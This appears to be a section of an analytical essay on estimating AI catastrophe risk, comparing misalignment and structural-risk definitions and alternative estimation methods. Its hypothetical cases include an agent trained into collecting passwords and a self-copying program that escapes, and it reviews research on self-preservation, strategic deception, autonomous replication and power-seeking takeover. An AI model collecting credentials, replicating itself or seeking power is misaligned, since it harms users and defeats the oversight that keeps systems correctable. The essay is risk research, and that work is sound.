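The password-collecting agent is a case of misalignment, even though blind selection produced it. The only doubt is about its objective. A habit is not quite a goal, so someone who thinks a system must be pursuing an objective to have a faulty one could exclude the agent under Carlsmith's definition. For practical purposes it is still a misalignment problem, because one developer can remove the faulty exercises without anyone else's cooperation, as Anthropic did.

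The self-copying program is harder to classify. If somebody had released it deliberately, it would be misuse. But its designers didn't intend it to spread, and the cause is in the program, so Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment covers it. Carlsmith's definition probably doesn't, because the program isn't pursuing anything. Once the program has escaped, its spread starts to look structural, since one careful computer owner can do little while millions of others leave their machines infected. But the company could have prevented this by itself, so I wouldn't call it a structural risk.

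The purchasing agents belong under structural risk because their unreadable record format spread through customers' choices, not through any agent's training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two sources of selection pressure. Training adjusts an individual system, while the choices of developers, customers and regulators determine which systems people copy, replace or ban. The paper also separates selection from competition, since firms could compete fiercely for years without any selection among their agents if nobody ever changed or replaced one.

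The same catastrophe could easily count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition. If the supplier retrained its agents every quarter on data about which of them had kept their contracts, the market's selection would become a training signal, and training would be a cause of the agents' preference for unreadable records.

### Would aligning every system be enough?

Under published definitions, whether a risk is structural depends on what would happen if one person or system were different. Considering a change to every system can give another answer. Suppose a thousand developers each release a password-collecting agent. The risk looks structural because correcting one agent would hardly reduce the danger, but it also looks like large-scale misalignment because correcting all of them would end it. The long-running dispute between Critch and Christiano is about whether correcting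 every system would be enough.

Critch argues that AI systems can each be aligned with their own users and still jointly disempower people. Hammond and colleagues agree that alignment is not enough. They define it as ensuring that a system acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. They argue that even capable agents that are aligned in this sense and have very similar objectives can together produce disastrous outcomes.

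Some invented figures show how. Suppose a thousand firms each save $1 million by dismissing their human buyers and relying on agents. Each dismissal makes the city's food supply a little more fragile, at an expected cost of $3 million spread evenly over all the firms, or $3,000 each. A perfectly aligned adviser would tell any one firm to go ahead, because the firm would gain

$1,000,000 − $3,000 = $997,000

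But if all thousand firms take this advice, each of them ends up with

$1,000,000 − (1,000 × $3,000) = −$2,000,000

Every adviser has served its own firm well, yet every firm is $2 million worse off than if no firm had dismissed its buyers. The calculation leaves out the residents who depend on the food supply, because no adviser acts on their behalf.

Christiano and Carlsmith reply that solving alignment for individual systems would remove most of the danger. Critch's own story of the production web partly supports them. No shareholder, manager or customer wants the story's automated companies to use up people's drinking water, so by Carlsmith's definition the machines have a faulty objective. If the machines did what their owners wanted, the owners could tell them to stop.

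Aligned systems might also help people escape the trap in the example. An agreement to keep the human buyers would be worth $2 million to each firm, so an adviser that understood the whole situation would have good reason to suggest one. It could also help draft the agreement and check that others were complying. People have sometimes reached agreements of this kind without AI help. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

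This reply works better against the production web than against the purchasing agents. The production web's owners would at least have a useful order to give. In the purchasing case, each agent already obeys its firm, and switching one off would hurt that firm without saving the city. The firms would have to cooperate, which alignment makes easier but doesn't guarantee. They would also have to act in time, because an agreement is easy to carry out while the human buyers are still employed but may be impossible once nobody remembers how to do the job.

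So the dispute depends largely on whether better AI would do more to help people cooperate or to speed up the competition that makes cooperation necessary. There is little evidence either way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that bears on a small part of the question. Populations of language models played a repeated game in which each player did better by being selfish but the group did better by cooperating, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time across generations. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent.

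The same selection pressure therefore had different results for different models, which suggests that a developer's choices can matter even when the danger comes from selection among many agents. This somewhat favours Christiano and Carlsmith's view. But the models are old, the game was simple, and the useful trait was a willingness to cooperate with other agents. A developer could build a system that lacked this trait and still served its own user perfectly.

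### The dispute since 2025

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extended Critch's argument from companies to whole societies, which may stop serving people once those societies no longer need human work. Many later writers accept that this is a structural or systemic problem. They agree less about how much alignment would help, or whether alignment researchers should work on it.

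Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because an AI developer has little power over them, and because each may need its own remedy and often new norms or institutions. But they expect their work to help indirectly, because if developers can train a model to follow almost any target, governments can require models to meet targets that are hard to state precisely, such as keeping a customer free to change supplier. This is a modest version of Christiano and Carlsmith's position, since governments would still have to use alignment to address these risks.

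Hammond and colleagues want safety researchers to address part of the problem by making AI systems better at reaching outcomes that benefit all their principals. They accept that this can help less when the principals are bitterly opposed, but they think zero-sum situations are fairly rare and that well-meaning people often drift into conflict. Training agents to cooperate is a technical remedy for a structural risk, so the kind of remedy doesn't always cleanly separate structural risk from misalignment risk.

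Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) covered a narrower subject in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. They excluded passive loss of control and merely unpredictable systems because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking for much the same reason.

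This is a reasonable way to limit a review, but all eight properties belong to individual systems. A purchasing agent could lack all of them and still help to make a city dependent, so the 19 studies provide almost no evidence about blind selection among firms. They provide slightly more about the self-copying program, since two of them tested whether models could replicate themselves, with conflicting results.

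Uuk and colleagues also warn regulators that a danger with complicated causes can look less well supported than a simpler one that is no more serious. This warning applies even more to the cases they left out, where the cause is spread over thousands of firms and testing any single model would not reveal it.

### Counting a case twice, or not at all

Disagreement about labels becomes a problem when alignment researchers estimate one part of the risk, governance researchers estimate another, and somebody adds the results. It does no harm if one person estimates the whole risk. The next table gives invented probabilities for five kinds of catastrophe and assumes that no two happen together. It shows how many times each one is counted in the sum under broad and narrow definitions.

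| Kind of catastrophe | Probability | Times counted, broad definitions | Times counted, narrow definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically aware systems seek power | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Training rewards habits that gain influence | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Competing firms become dependent on AI | 3% | 2 | 0 |
| A self-copying program gets out of control | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| AI undermines nuclear deterrence and war follows | 2% | 1 | 1 |
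| Sum | 11.5% | 14.5% | 7% |

Under broad definitions, the alignment researchers count every catastrophe that aligning all the systems might have prevented, and the governance researchers count every one that correcting a single system would not have prevented. Both groups count the competing firms, so their 3 points are included twice. Under narrow definitions, the alignment researchers count only strategically aware systems that seek power. The governance researchers count only harm in which no AI system plays a direct part, and leave the firms to the alignment researchers. Neither group counts the firms, the training habits or the self-copying program, so the total omits 4.5 points. The broad total is twice the narrow one, although everyone agrees about how likely each catastrophe is.

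Readers of published work could easily make either error. Christiano's measurement story is one of the misaligned-takeover scenarios in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, and it also appears on the *Clarifications* post's list of risks with structural causes. Someone who added the survey's share for misaligned takeover to a separate estimate of structural risk based on that list would count the story twice. Conversely, Carlsmith's six premises exclude the purchasing agents, Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control, and Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside. These exclusions are explicit, but a reader who combined all three works would still learn nothing about how likely the purchasing catastrophe is.

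Another mistake is to treat the shares of risk that each remedy would remove as if they didn't overlap. Suppose that, of ten equally likely catastrophes, aligning every system would prevent seven and changing incentives would prevent six. Either remedy could prevent four of the ten, as with the Uber crash, where a working brake or less pressure on the engineers might have been enough. An alignment researcher could then correctly call 70 percent of the risk preventable by alignment, and a governance researcher could correctly call 60 percent preventable by better incentives. Together, the two remedies would prevent nine of the ten catastrophes (7 + 6 − 4 = 9).

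Each case must go in only one category when the risks are added up, and the most workable test is whether one developer acting alone could have prevented the catastrophe. By that test, the password-collecting agent and the self-copying program count as misalignment and accidents, even if competition made their developers careless. The purchasing agents count as structural risk, even if better-aligned agents would have warned their owners. If a thousand developers all make the same training mistake, the resulting catastrophe is also structural, even though every one of their systems is misaligned, because no developer could have prevented it alone.

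## Can the risk be estimated without the premise?

Several people have estimated or mapped the risk of AI catastrophe without requiring AI systems to understand power. Most replace strategic awareness with another condition or start from a different question, such as how humanity might survive. Their analyses cover more kinds of catastrophe than Carlsmith's, but few include a numerical estimate.

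### Knowing about oneself instead of about power

Hadshar's 2023 evidence review replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, which is easier to test, but the early results conflicted. Hadshar cites one team whose models did not know some basic facts about themselves and another whose model answered the same questions with 85 percent accuracy.

The drawback is that situational awareness, unlike strategic awareness, doesn't explain why a system would try to gain power. Hadshar instead includes the condition because a model may need to understand its own situation before it can make plans that succeed in disempowering people.

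Carlsmith's argument deals with success in premise 5. Someone who followed Hadshar's reasoning could therefore drop awareness from the definition in premise 1 and instead assign premise 5 a lower probability for systems that lack it. Clumsy systems that openly seized money or computers would then count towards the trillion dollars of damage, even if they rarely got any further.

Hadshar gives no probability and calls the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The review draws partly on interviews with six researchers, none of them sceptical about existential risk from AI.

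*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, where Hadshar worked, includes an argument with no awareness condition of either kind. The argument is that people will build AI agents and fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that these agents will gain the power to achieve their goals because developers will build or select them to be highly competent. This covers a system that reliably achieves its goals without understanding why it succeeds, but it assumes that competence leads to power, the step Carlsmith's definition was meant to support.

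The purchasing agents' goals are not at fault, so they fit AI Impacts' separate argument about destructive competition rather than this one. In that argument, selection favours any behaviour that survives well. AI Impacts gives no probability for either argument.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), use only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They estimate the risk by considering how either premise could fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy it ("oversight").

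Humanity is lost only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau, alignment fails)

If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of coming true, assuming the earlier ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 6.25 percent. The risk is 66 percent if each chance is 10 percent, and 0.01 percent if each is 90 percent. The three philosophers think the 0.01 percent estimate is unreasonably optimistic. They point out that to keep the risk to 5 percent, even someone who puts the chance of some plateau at 80 percent must think that alignment or oversight has at least a 75 percent chance of working if no plateau occurs. The remaining risk is then 25 percent of 20 percent, which is 5 percent.

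"Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival. The definition doesn't require planning or awareness. It could describe millions of systems of roughly human ability that run much of the economy, and it also covers systems that terrorists could use to destroy humanity.

The 6.25 percent estimate is not comparable with Carlsmith's 5.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith might well call that an existential catastrophe.

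Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that having no idea what will happen implies a higher probability of doom than one might first think, because of how the layers of safety relate to one another. The estimate depends on what a person is indifferent between. Even odds at each of the four steps give a 6.25 percent probability of doom, but dividing belief equally among the five outcomes (four kinds of survival, and doom) gives 20 percent.

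If the purchasing agents destroyed humanity, all four survival stories would have failed, so in principle this method covers that outcome. But oversight means catching systems that have the goal of destroying humanity, and no purchasing agent has that goal, so inspectors would find nothing wrong. Someone who pictured hostile machines while rating oversight would probably rate it too highly.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) argues that a scenario affects an estimate only if the estimator has explicitly considered it, whatever category it logically belongs to. For example, he says, people may forget that humanity could survive because many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, prevent one another from taking over. He adds that a catch-all category for other ways to survive would not help, because nobody can judge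 the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

Overlooking a survival story makes doom look more likely, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, which rarely misses the real one. But people know from experience why friends skip parties, and nobody has any experience of humanity surviving extremely powerful AI.

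The upper bound can also be too low, because overlooking a way for one of the four stories to fail lowers the estimate, whereas overlooking a way to survive raises it. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives an example in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A technical plateau might not save humanity if the danger comes from many ordinary AI systems that gradually make society fragile. She compares this to a financial crisis, which doesn't require a single bank able to manipulate the world economy.

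Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time frame can accommodate such cases. If fairly weak AI caused human extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to do so, and there was no technical plateau in their sense. The four stories then still cover every logical possibility, but the first is much harder to judge, because one would need to know both how far the science can go and whether existing systems could ruin humanity within a few thousand years.

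### Sorting threats by cause or by speed

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts ten published threat models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for but not what they meant. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later.

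In eight of the ten models, including Carlsmith's, catastrophe results from misaligned power-seeking. In the other two, Critch's production web and Christiano's measurement story, it results from the interaction of multiple systems. Kenton and colleagues note that Christiano seems to have imagined some power-seeking in the measurement story, but they analyse a version without it.

This scheme allows for a catastrophe that no system planned. But it gives no probabilities, and it covers only misaligned AI, so the purchasing agents, which do what their firms ask, fit one of its paths to catastrophe but none of its causes. Kenton and colleagues also think people are more likely to be able to fix the problems in Christiano's story because it has no adversary. They were judging how well each threat model would help them choose alignment research projects, a standard that disfavors dangers that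 need other remedies.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts catastrophes by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Neither definition depends on what any AI system knows. The purchasing agents fit the accumulative type if, say, a war or a flood exposes a dependence nobody had noticed.

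However, slow catastrophes can involve strategically aware AI. Cappelen and colleagues observe that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. Carlsmith's premises therefore already cover some accumulative catastrophes, and adding a figure for accumulative risk to his 5.1 percent would count them twice.

Kasirzadeh gives no such figure and leaves the question of when small harms become critical to other work. She also points out that Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". His phrase about destroying humanity's long-term potential seems to allow for a gradual loss, but requiring a single event seems to rule that out. Anyone who uses his definition for an estimate needs to choose between the two readings.

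*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's division to systemic risks and classes mass unemployment and human enfeeblement as accumulative. It separately lists situational awareness as one of five dangerous capabilities. On this approach, awareness can make a system more dangerous, but not every AI risk depends on it.

### An estimate with two figures

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates that if people develop AGI by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe is 5.7 percent through loss of control and 6.0 percent through other AI-related causes.

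The entrants started with forecasts from the site Metaculus. Its users gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying these gives about 17 percent. The entrants divided this by 65 percent, their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2070, and got 26 percent.

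They then divided the catastrophes into 16 types according to how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems were aligned. For each type, they judged how often people would lose control of AGI and how often humanity could recover. By this reckoning, 22 percent of AI catastrophes involve loss of control and are permanent, and 23 percent are permanent without it:

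26% × 22% ≈ 5.7% and 26% × 23% ≈ 6.0%

The starting figures count only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, so they leave out much of what blind selection could do, including a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. Dividing by 65 percent assumes that AI causes no catastrophes in worlds where AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. If the risk in those worlds were 5 percent, they would account for 1.75 of the 17 percentage points, and the 26 percent estimate would fall to about 23.5 percent.

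| Approach | What it uses instead of strategic awareness | Does it count the purchasing agents? | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Situational awareness | No | None given |
| AI Impacts, competent agents | High competence | No | None given |
| Cappelen and colleagues | The capability to threaten humanity's survival | Yes, if the estimator thinks of them | 6.25% with even odds |
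| *Threat Model Literature Review* | Technical cause and path | In part | None given |
| Kasirzadeh | How the catastrophe unfolds | Yes | None given |
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Whether people lose control of AGI | Only if a great many people die | 5.7% and 6.0%, given AGI by 2070 |

### Reporting a lower bound

Someone who prefers to keep Carlsmith's six premises can still repair the estimate, most easily by presenting the product of their probabilities as a lower bound, which leaves the argument intact. Carlsmith comes close to this in his introduction, where his 5 percent estimate is for catastrophes "from scenarios in which (1)–(6) are true".

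A lower bound doesn't show how much higher the total risk might be. Suppose a government puts the existential risk from pandemics at 3 percent. If it knows that the risk from AI is at least 5 percent, it can conclude that AI is the larger danger. If its figure for pandemics were 8 percent, the same lower bound wouldn't show which danger is larger. People who quote the number may also leave out the words "at least".

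Combining the lower bound with an upper bound, as Dung suggests, helps with the first problem and provides a check. If someone whose lower bound is 5.1 percent gives each of the four survival stories a 60 percent chance, the upper bound is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent. If both figures are about the same event and period, at least one of them must be wrong. To keep the upper bound from failing as it does in Vredenburgh's example, the estimator should also ask, for each survival story, whether the purchasing agents could defeat it.

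### Adding a line for unaware routes

Another repair is to separately estimate the risk from routes to catastrophe that don't depend on strategic awareness, and add it to the original estimate. This requires a rule for sorting cases. A workable one is to ask whether any system's knowledge of power helped cause the loss of control. If it did, the case belongs under the six premises, provided it meets them. If that knowledge played no part, the case belongs in the separate estimate, even if the agents understood power perfectly well.

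The template below covers one unaware route, dependence on useful AI. The figures are invented.

| Question for the estimator | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the event, and what is the deadline? | Extinction or permanent loss of control over humanity's future by 2070, as in the six premises |
| 2. What belongs on this line? | Cases where no system's knowledge of power helped to cause the loss |
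| 3. How likely is AI to do most essential work by then? | 70% |
| 4. If it does, how likely are people to depend on it with no workable substitute? | 30% |
| 5. If they do, how likely are they to fail to restore one before the loss is permanent? | 15% |
| 6. If they fail, how likely is this to be an existential catastrophe? | 80% |
| 7. In what share of these cases would power-seeking AI also cause a catastrophe that the six premises count? | One-fifth |
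| 8. What evidence would change these answers? | Trials in which cities buy food without the agents, and counts of people still trained to do it |

Multiplying the answers to questions 3 to 6 gives 2.5 percent. One fifth of that is already included in the estimate from the six premises, so 2.0 percent remains to be added. With the first two credences updated, the six premises give 9.6 percent, so the total is 11.6 percent, which is between the low and high illustrative totals for 2026.

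Question 8 matters because there is so little evidence behind the other answers. Vredenburgh notes that since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to measure how badly a sudden shock would hurt banks, and she calls for similar ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI. If a city could feed itself for a month without its AI agents, the answers to questions 4 and 5 should be lower.

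A separate line can still give an estimate that is too low, for the same reasons as Carlsmith's product, or too high if the example is vivid. It also reduces the remaining gap but doesn't close it, since a self-copying program would need another line with different questions. In the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median respondent gave 20 percent to "other scenarios", more than to any of the five listed, though individual answers varied widely.

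### Treating awareness as a matter of degree

Since strategic awareness comes in degrees, an estimate could use several levels instead of a yes-or-no condition. The estimator would give each level a probability and a rate of catastrophe, multiply the two, and add up the results across levels.

| How well the most aware widely used systems understand power by 2070 | Probability | Rate of catastrophe | Points added |
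|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Well enough to use it in small plans | 30% | 6% | 1.8 |
| About as well as people do | 60% | 12% | 7.2 |
| Total | | | 9.2 |

An estimate that counted only the top level would be 7.2 percent. With several levels, a borderline system no longer goes from full weight to none because of how someone reads a definition. This matters because today's best agents are borderline cases.

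There is no agreed scale for how well an AI system understands power, and tests of situational awareness measure something else. Anyone making the estimate also has to assign a rate to each level of understanding, with little evidence for any of them.

A finer scale also does little for the purchasing agents, because their file format would make them spread at every level of awareness. The total would include their danger only if the estimator added it to the rate for each level, which means estimating it separately anyway. Levels help when it is unclear which systems count as aware, but it is better to give a separate line to routes on which awareness makes no difference.

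### What a broader event gives up

The broadest way to remove the premise is to ask for the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI. That question covers every route to catastrophe, but if one person answers 5 percent and another 50, neither can tell from the answers where they disagree. Carlsmith split his argument into six premises, so he could see which ones he and the superforecasters disagreed about. Dung expects more general arguments to make the probabilities harder to estimate as well, if people find concrete scenarios easier to judge than general principles.

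An estimate for a broad event also gives less guidance on prevention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps risks as detailed causal pathways so that people can design safeguards for each stage. Cappelen and colleagues find that even their four survival stories require different work, some of it conflicting. For example, if humanity's best hope is a ban on further research, an accident that frightens governments might help bring one about, so a safeguard that prevents the accident might make the ban less likely.

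That strategy depends on warnings, which may not come if dependence grows slowly. Vredenburgh notes that before a financial system reaches its tipping point, a bank short of cash can borrow from other banks, so its difficulties don't lead to stricter rules. In the same way, a firm whose purchasing agent fails can borrow stock from a neighbour as long as the neighbour's agent works. Someone who had estimated the risk from this route separately would know to test the whole city's supply instead of waiting for an accident.

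The contest entrants put the total risk at about 12 percent, which a funder comparing AI with other dangers would want to know. But they advised Open Philanthropy to look beyond misaligned power-seeking, to nuclear war and engineered pandemics made worse by AI, because their separate estimates for the two kinds of risk were almost equal.
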